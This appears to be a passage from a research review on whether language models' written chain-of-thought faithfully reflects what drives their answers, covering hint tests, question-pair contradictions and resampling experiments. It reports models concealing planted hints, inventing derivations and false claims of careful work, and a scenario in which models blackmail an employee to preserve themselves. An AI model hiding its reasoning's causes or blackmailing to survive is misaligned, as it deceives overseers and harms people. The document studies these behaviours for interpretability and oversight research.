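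Models also acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule more often than hints that involved social pressure. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may have less to explain when a hint is helpful, because it can find a sound argument for the same answer. If so, the text is most likely to omit the influences that would surprise a reader least.

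Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the gap may exist because final answers are shorter and stick to the question. Either way, someone who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

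### Newer models and the effect of training

Dhoot and colleagues ran the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer. The simple hint was a block of data in the prompt that listed a wrong answer. All 11 models followed it more often than chance would predict. Corrected for chance, the rate at which models followed the hint without acknowledging it ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5.

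Following a hint and leaving it out of the written reasoning were separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was only average in how often it left the hint out. GPT-5.5 followed the hint less often but was the least likely to mention it when it did. The figure for GPT-5.5 is somewhat uncertain because the judge presumably read OpenAI's summary of the reasoning, which could have dropped a mention that was in the original. The same applies to Opus 4.8.

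Anthropic reports in its own assessment of Opus 4.8 that the model's written reasoning reflects its subsequent behaviour well. This does not establish that the reasoning includes the causes of that behaviour, because a text can accurately describe what a model is about to do and still omit why.

Dhoot and colleagues looked for the source of the omissions in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After learning to imitate worked examples, the model followed 19% of the hints and, after correction for chance, failed to acknowledge 43% of those it followed. It often derived the right answer, noted that the planted one was different, and openly switched to it. The next stage trained the model on comparisons between better and worse responses. It then followed only 15% of the hints but left 57% of those unacknowledged. It tended to look for a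 new derivation of the planted answer and present it as its own insight. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of hints it followed to 10% without significantly changing how often it acknowledged them. These results come from one family of models, but they show that training can make a model less easily influenced and also less likely to acknowledge the influence when it occurs.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

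Planted hints are artificial, and ordinary prompts may not contain them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They used 4,834 pairs of questions that make the same comparison in opposite orders, so the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no.

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that the comparison makes no real sense for places on different continents, and again answered no, this time incorrectly. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126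 of 200 at the second. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the model applied the hemisphere rule only when the rule led to no.

Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
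- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs. Raising that model's limit to 64,000 tokens made it slightly less faithful. It had often declined to answer because it lacked information, but with the higher limit it wrote more and sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no.

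The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, such as a film's release date. Its written reasoning could then accurately reflect how it reached each answer, even if the answers contradict each other. This could account for many unfaithful pairs, since about half of those in a typical model involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the model's lean towards yes or no can partly be read from its activations before the reasoning begins.

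The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous after several rounds of filtering, and an earlier version with more ambiguous questions gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. Ambiguity could therefore account for some of the few cases found in the best models. But the method would also miss a bias that tips an occasional close case, because it only detects biases strong enough to reverse most of the answers to one of the questions.

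### Illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They kept only solutions with correct answers, used a language model to find the steps the argument depended on, and checked whether any of those steps was clearly illogical but not acknowledged as such in the solution. They then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

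One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ there are positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that $n=1$ works and tried one set of values for $n=2$, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any $n$ of 2 or more. The answer is right, but the written reasoning contains no such examination.

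Three checks suggest that these shortcuts are not accidents. They also appeared on an exam released after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain all of them. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. The strongest models classified the same steps as illogical when shown them in a separate conversation. In all three pairs of models tested, the model trained to reason at length took fewer shortcuts.

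An invalid proof can still be a faithful report of the model's reasoning. Claude may have tried one case, guessed the pattern and stopped. If so, most of its text accurately records weak reasoning, and only the claim to have examined the constraints carefully is false. The model's ability to identify the gap in a new conversation doesn't show that it had detected the gap while writing the proof. A correct answer and a confident tone don't show that the model did the work its text describes.

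### METR's reply

METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that critics conclude too much from hint tests because the hints are so easy to use. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, but the steps needed to work out a harder hint should appear in its chain of thought.

To test this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder clues, a fake note about a code change, gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each model, METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model's measured chance of solving it was 1% or less when it had to answer immediately. METR paired the clues with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers were whole numbers too hard to guess, so a correct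 answer almost certainly came from the clue.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This strongly supports the claim that hard reasoning leaves a readable trace, but it relies on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. If the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, written reasoning that multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7 would pass even if it falsely attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR checked only whether the text mentioned the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

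METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the solver's output, but not the prompt, and asked it to detect whether the solver had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without written reasoning. So a model's output can contain evidence that something influenced its answer, even if the output doesn't mention that influence.

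This result may not carry over to other kinds of question. The runs with clues all used problems the solver couldn't do, and the runs without clues used problems it could, so the detector may have been responding to failed attempts followed by a sudden correct answer. That pattern would be missing on a question of judgement, where a model can write a decent argument for several answers. METR also had to write an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt could have made the models mention clues more often than they normally would.

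### Testing the reply on newer models

Dhoot and colleagues tested a similar argument, which Emmons and colleagues had made in 2025 using only Google's Gemini models. In one of their complex hints, letters are numbered from A = 0, and the model has to add X and D and find the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26, and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to option C.

Unacknowledged following fell close to the level expected by chance for most of the 11 models. For GPT-5.5 it dropped from 38 percentage points to 5. For Qwen3.5-122B it was still 17 points, although that model's hints were of a different kind. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always showed that it was doing so. These results favour METR's position, but Dhoot and colleagues note that the experiment can't show whether a model ignores a complex hint because it can't work it out silently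 or because it is less inclined to act on a hint once it has to reason about it.

They then compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning to measure how much it needed its chain of thought to decode each kind of hint. This differed between models, so a hint that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force another. Most models needed written reasoning to decode hints based on multiplying large numbers, but it raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. Those hints are also easier than they look, because only the remainder after division by 4 matters, and that depends only on the last two digits of each factor.

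The models often wrote out the steps for decoding a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. The rate at which they followed a hint without acknowledging it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, including the easily decoded hints. If they wrote out steps only when necessary, they would have left many more of those hints out of their text. The written reasoning therefore reveals more than METR's argument alone would predict, but this depends on a habit that training could change.

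METR's reply does not cover simple influences on the answer, such as deference to a professor or a tendency to answer "no". These can settle an answer before the model has weighed anything, so they matter a great deal for whether the chain of thought records deliberation.

### Omission and fabrication

Leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one. If the model in the car example wrote that 20 divided by 12.5 is 1.6, it would be inventing a time to fit the professor's answer. A reader could fix an omission by adding the missing factor, but would have to discard part of an invented explanation. Tests with wrong hints tend to produce both faults together, because a long argument for a wrong answer usually has to contain a mistake or an invention.

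Barez and colleagues describe a case where evidence from inside the network confirms that the written reasoning was invented. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, but researchers who traced the computation found that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8. Barez and colleagues call this kind of text actively misleading and treat it as worse than text that omits a memorised shortcut, which is incomplete but not false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found both kinds without planting hints. Some texts gave a wrong cause, while others left out so much of the decision that a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do.

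*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that much of the reasoning hint tests count as unfaithful is only incomplete. The experimenters generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance approached 90% for a small Gemma model at $k=16$. When the answer was hidden in a data tag or marked with black squares, increasing $k$ hardly raised the chance for the small models. But a user normally reads only one response, and if it omits the hint, it is incomplete even if another response might have mentioned it.

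The same paper makes a stronger point about what the rest of the text does. An unmentioned hint can influence the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. The paper separates these effects by mixing prompts and chains of thought:

$$\text{Direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

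Here $x$ is the question, $x_h$ is the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ are the chains of thought the model wrote for each, and $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer. The indirect effect measures how $p$ changes when the model gets the original question with the reasoning it wrote for the hinted one. With the professor hint, that reasoning raised $p$ for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though a judge had found no mention of the professor in it. But the judge caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned the hint.

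If the effect is real, it changes how to read the early results. A hint can slightly change many sentences without being mentioned in any of them, so the bias in the 2023 experiments may have affected the answer through the text. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes those experiments as roughly holding the text constant while the bias changed the answer, which would mean the bias bypassed the text. But the text was not constant, because it argued for a different answer when the bias was present.

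An indirect effect through the written reasoning shows that the answer depends on that reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee favours one candidate and reads out only the files that help that candidate. The committee's discussion really does settle the outcome, but the minutes won't show why the chair chose those files. Similarly, a hint can shape the reasoning a model writes, and that reasoning can determine the answer without mentioning the hint.

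Written reasoning can also make a model less likely to follow a hint. When Dhoot and colleagues made the final version of OLMo 3 answer without written reasoning, it followed simple hints 19 percentage points more often than chance. When it could reason first, it did so 7 points more often than chance, but about half the time it followed a hint, it still did not acknowledge the hint in its text.

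## Cutting, editing and resampling the written reasoning

Hint tests change the prompt, but researchers can also change the chain of thought itself to measure how much the answer causally depends on it. They can cut it short, insert a mistake, reword it, delete a step, or have the model rewrite everything after a chosen point. These experiments suggest that a few steps strongly affect the answer and that most have little effect on their own. But the model may still be using a step that shows no effect, because it may have another way to reach the same answer.

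### Stopping the model early

Lanham and colleagues cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer as it did after its full reasoning, it did not need the remaining sentences to reach it. The researchers summarise the results as an area over the curve, which is roughly the share of early answers that differ from the final one, averaged over the cutting points. A score of 0 means the model would have given its final answer before writing any reasoning. The table also shows the scores from a test in which they inserted a mistake into the reasoning.

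| Task | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems but fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. It also often changed the answers to the logic questions, but raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point, and accuracy on passage completion fell.

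Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models relied on the reasoning less as they grew larger and as the problems got easier. A stronger model can more often reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, so writing it out changes the answer less often.

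Those chains of thought were short. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studies the much longer ones that reasoning models write and also finds a point, often well before the reasoning ends, after which further steps don't change the answer's probability.

### Putting a mistake in

In one of the algebra problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then had another model change the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The first model continued from there to 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the text.

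In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a larger version of this test on three small models. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they changed one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

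| Model | Grade-school maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

All three models followed more errors on material that was harder for them. The figures for the puzzles are probably too high, because the scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. People who labelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations found that it had followed the error in 24% of the puzzles, 15% of the exam questions and none of the maths problems. In the cleanest comparison, which used the same kind of edit on both sides, a changed number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths but 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic. This fits the theory of serial depth.

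Jia and Mu's test does not show that the reasoning on easy tasks is decorative, as they describe it. A model that recovers from an error does so by writing more text, and its answer may depend on that text. The recovery shows only that the model did not rely on the wrong step. Jia and Mu also tried to separate silent recoveries from ones where the model pointed out the error, but the share counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

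The distilled model followed far fewer errors than the other two, which suggests that training on long reasoning teaches a model to catch them. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found the same in nine open reasoning models. They made seven kinds of change at five points in each chain and sampled eight continuations after each change. The models nearly always recovered. In one chain about a two-digit number, they inserted a passage about the federal government's power to end slavery. The model wrote "Wait", wrote that the passage was about the Civil War, and returned to the number. Every model had already solved every maths, science and logic problem without interference, so the result may not hold for problems at the edge of a model's ability.

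Expressions of doubt became much more common just after most of these edits and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. To test whether the doubt helps, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after the edits. Adding it raised the share of logic problems that the models usually got right by about 20 percentage points when the edit had inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought early on. The gain was mostly under three points for the other edits. "Wait" can therefore change what a model does next, regardless of what was happening in the network when the model wrote it.

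They also had one model finish another's reasoning after the first 30%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65.3% of problems when it continued its own text and 67.1% when it continued the text of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% when it continued the small model's text. Accuracy depended much more on which model finished the reasoning than on which one started it.

### Changing only the wording

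Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each chain of thought without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed. It would have dropped if the answers had depended on information encoded in the original wording beyond its plain meaning, because rewording would have destroyed that information.

In the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested, rewording the reasoning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including inserting false statements. The reworded text kept the content but expressed doubt in only 7% of sentences, compared with about 15% in ordinary chains. In what the models wrote after the rewording, the figure was 8%. Most of the models also wrote much less, often by around 60%, although two wrote far more.

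Anyone can see that the doubt is missing, so this is not evidence of a private code. The models seem to continue in the style of the existing text, and a confident style leads them to check less. The short chains in the 2023 test contained little checking to begin with. An answer can therefore depend on the style of the text as well as its content, which makes it hard to edit only the content.

### Deleting one step at a time

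Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. They call the share of deletions that change the answer *necessity*, and the share of single steps that are enough to recover the answer *sufficiency*. These are some of their results on grade-school maths:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
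| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |

There are several reasons to doubt Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that o4-mini and the DeepSeek models genuinely reason, because reinforcement learning taught them to, and that most of the other models' written reasoning is decorative. OpenAI doesn't return its models' raw reasoning, so the steps deleted in tests of those models must have come from the visible response. The figures for o4-mini also look wrong. On short reviews that are either positive or negative, it recovered its answer from a single step only 1.6% of the time. Guessing would match the answer about half the time, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer. The necessity test would also count an unusable answer as a change.

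Kimi K2.5 solved 2% of the maths problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned first, so it plainly needed the reasoning. Yet deleting a step almost never changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding and infer that the content of the steps doesn't matter. A simpler explanation is that the steps repeat one another. If a model writes "so the total is 408" and later "therefore 408 bottles", deleting either sentence still leaves the total in the text.

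*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering single steps had little effect, and attributes this to redundancy. Its main results instead come from removing everything except a chosen set of steps to test whether that set was enough.

### When an answer has more than one sufficient cause

An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 internally and also writes the steps that lead to 408. Deleting a written step or disrupting the internal result, but not both, leaves the answer unchanged because the model can still get it from the other source. Each experiment on its own therefore suggests that the part it removed had no effect. But the model may normally take its answer from the text and use the internal result only when the text doesn't provide it.

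Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out for models with very low necessity. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most one, so necessity should be at most $1/k$. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on the reviews would require 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality gives a maximum for $k$, not a minimum. Two complete routes are enough to bring measured necessity to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

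Zhao, Sun and colleagues designed a score that can detect some of the dependence that single deletions miss. A step can work together with the steps before it, so that the answer needs both, or it can be an alternative to them, as when a model checks a result by a second method. To cover both cases, they measure how much a change to a step $s$ shifts the model's confidence in its answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the earlier steps corrupted as well:

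$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}(s)|\right)$$

A second method that the model could fall back on would score low on the first part and high on the second. Even so, most steps score close to zero. For a Qwen 2.5 model on hard competition maths, the average was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. About 12% of the model's self-checks scored below 0.005. In some of these cases the check was correct, but after the experimenters corrupted the steps before it, the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

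That is better evidence that those checks are decorative than a deletion test can give. The score is less reliable for other kinds of step, because Zhao and colleagues corrupt a step by slightly changing its numbers and then force an answer immediately. A sentence such as "let's try working backwards" has no numbers to change, and its effect would appear only in the reasoning that follows.

### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

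A more general approach asks which way information travels. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the reasoning, $P \to C \to A$, or bypass it, $P \to A$. They require three things of a faithful chain of thought:

- It is *sufficient* if it settles the answer, so that the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
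- It is *complete* if the prompt adds nothing further about the answer once the reasoning is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer.

Written steps that end in 408 are sufficient for that answer, but they are not necessary if the network had already computed 408 and does not use them. If a professor's opinion in the prompt pushes the model towards an answer without affecting the written steps, those steps are not a complete account of what produced the answer.

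To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. For the other two properties, they block the answer's attention either to the prompt or to the reasoning and measure how far its probabilities move. For necessity this gives

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

which is zero if the model gives the same probabilities without access to its reasoning. They also have a version that blocks nothing. It calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's vector, $g_t$, and takes the share of that sensitivity that falls on the reasoning:

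$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

They tested the measures on answers that two models had changed because of a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as expected, but KL-Nec, which blocks the reasoning and measures how far the answer moves, ranked it lower. With only two models, a measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck, so the test only weakly supports the measures that succeeded. It does show that KL-Nec's approach can mislead.

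Even when attention to the prompt is blocked, the answer can still draw on information about the prompt in the stored activations of the reasoning tokens. High scores would therefore show that information passes through those positions, but not that the words carry it.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, intervene on those activations directly. They run a model with and without a chain of thought, then replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with ones from the run without reasoning. If $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ is the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the drop after the same operation on other tokens, the influence of the reasoning is

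$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

This was zero for factual questions and as high as 0.56 for one logic problem. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypassing the reasoning is the dominant pattern, but their main table covers eight questions and a model with half a billion parameters. The model gave even the most likely reference answer a probability of only about 1 in 200,000, so the test measured changes in answers the model would almost never have produced. The method could be useful on larger models, but this pilot can't support a general claim.

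### Resampling from a given sentence

In resampling, the experimenter keeps a chain of thought up to some point, lets the model write the rest many times, and records the outcome each time. This avoids inserting text the model didn't write into its reasoning.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this 100 times for each sentence in 20 chains written by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For a sentence $S_i$, they compare the answers the model reaches after writing it with the answers it reaches when it writes a different sentence $T_i$ there:

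$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ leaves out cases where the model simply wrote the same thing again in other words.

Forcing an early answer made calculations appear most important, because the model's answer changes once it has a result. With resampling, the most important sentences were instead those that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty and backtracked. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started from the idea that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Once the model decides to examine the leading digit, the arithmetic that follows is nearly inevitable, so the decision matters more than the arithmetic. Forcing an early answer would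 miss the decision's importance, because the model has not yet worked out anything new at that point.

### Measuring the advantage of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, turn the same idea into a signed quantity with a concept from reinforcement learning. Let $V(s)$ be the chance that the model ends at its original final answer if it continues from the text $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be that chance once it has also written the step $a$. The advantage of the step is the difference:

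$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Bogdan and colleagues' measure captures any shift among the possible answers, whereas the advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards the answer it eventually gave. Du and colleagues estimated the advantage by generating 50 continuations from each step. They call a step consequential if it very probably changes the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

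In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, but this changed nothing. Later it wrote, in much the same tone, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it had found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off and even less with it on. Harder problem sets produced more responses with at least one consequential step. The test can miss small shifts spread over many steps, because 50 samples are too few to detect them reliably.

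Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of a *correct* answer over the course of each response. With thinking off, the smallest model's chance stayed above 50% from the first step to the last in 24% of responses. With thinking on, that share rose to 61%. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, not because the model finds the answer during it.

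That conclusion doesn't follow. The chance at the first step is an average over continuations that contain all of the reasoning. A high value shows that the model reliably reaches the answer when it writes out its reasoning, not that it could answer without writing. Someone who always gets 17 × 24 right on paper has a high chance of success before starting to write, but may still need the paper. Du and colleagues themselves note that a step that works out part of a logical expression can be indispensable and still have zero advantage, because the model would have written it, or something equivalent, in every continuation. They also left out thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. Those were probably responses to problems the model found hard, so 61% may be too high.

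Wrong answers give better evidence that the outcome was open. With thinking on, only 12.4% of wrong responses were likely from the first step to end at the wrong answer they eventually gave. The chance of reaching that answer rose gradually in 59% of wrong responses and jumped in a single step in 24%. In most of these responses, a different continuation could have led to a different answer, and what the model wrote helped determine the result. This meets part of the definition of deliberation, but it doesn't show that the model was weighing considerations when it made the error.

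Readers can't easily tell which steps matter. Du and colleagues asked language models to rate the importance of each step from the text, then trained some for the task. The trained judges scored about 0.3 on responses with wrong answers and at most 0.1 on responses with right ones. On the same scale, chance scores about 0.02 and a second set of resamples of the same steps scores between 0.5 and 0.65. Untrained judges did much worse than trained ones. The better score on wrong answers may come partly from an easy pattern, since the step that matters in those responses is often the one that states the answer.

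All these results come from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly working on maths, and only the smallest ran with thinking mode on. Larger models may show different patterns.

### Hints and motives in resampled reasoning

Du and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 stories in which most people judged the narrator to be in the wrong, with and without a planted hint that the narrator was not. By their measure, the share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, so the hint had nearly settled the answer before the reasoning started.

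The text can still carry a hint's influence, as the tests that mixed hinted and unhinted prompts and reasoning suggested. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how that influence builds up, using 40 chains of thought in which a model followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of the hinted reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers rose gradually, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Each sentence slightly favoured the suggested option, through which fact the model recalled or whether it went back to check. The word "wait" was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint.

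The two results are compatible. In Du and colleagues' test, the hint stays in the prompt, so every continuation is conditioned on it and no reasoning step seems to add anything. Macar and colleagues remove the hint, and the reasoning text alone still makes the model more likely to give the same answer. With the hint present, the answer is overdetermined by the hint and the reasoning it shaped.

Macar and colleagues also tested reasons that models state. In a fictional scenario, a model learns that an employee, Kyle, is having an affair and can blackmail him to protect itself. In some chains of thought, the model writes that its own survival comes first. Models often restate a deleted idea a few lines later, so the experimenters kept resampling until it no longer appeared anywhere. Sentences about survival were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often any of the four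 models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out the plan had more effect.

They suggest that the talk of survival is mostly post-hoc rationalization. That may be true, but the experiment removes only the words, and a concern with survival could still shape the plan through the model's activations without being written down.

### Edits that change how the model uses its text

Handwritten edits may be a poor guide to how unedited reasoning affects a model's decisions. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts, ethical concerns or other options into the blackmail reasoning. When they wrote the sentences themselves or took them from other chains of thought, the effect on the decision was usually close to zero. When they resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely.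 The model also ignored the handwritten sentences about twice as often as the resampled ones. Many earlier null results could therefore be due to clumsy edits, even if the models' answers did depend on the written reasoning.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. If the experimenters change the 511 to 611 just before the model adds 30, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it gave the edited number about half the time and the original number otherwise.

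Kang and colleagues take this last result to mean that the model often knew the answer independently of the text. That is possible, but the previous step still contained the numbers needed to calculate the total, so the model could have worked it out again from those.

When the model was allowed to write freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of 60 hand-labelled outputs. In 13% it carried the error through its steps but still gave the right answer. In another 10% it invented a step to return to the correct result. For example, it continued a sum that should have been 252 + 175 with 252 + 500 − 325. The invented step rationalizes an answer reached some other way, but the model might never have written it without the edit.

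They then examined attention during one step, adding the tens. When the model processed the edited text normally, it followed the edit 21.1% of the time. When they forced it to attend to each position as it does in unedited problems, it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. Forcing attention patterns from other edited problems gave 14.7%, so forcing alone can't explain the increase. The model apparently relies on the written number in ordinary use and attends elsewhere when the number looks wrong. An experimenter who saw only the 21.1% would wrongly conclude that the model mostly ignores the written step.

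The effect was weaker for most other steps, the experiment covers one model and one easy task, and imposed attention patterns are unnatural. But the objection applies to every edit a model can detect, and the reasoning models that recover so well from errors clearly detect many of them. Kang and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is also possible, because an intervention can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use and make an unused step look important.

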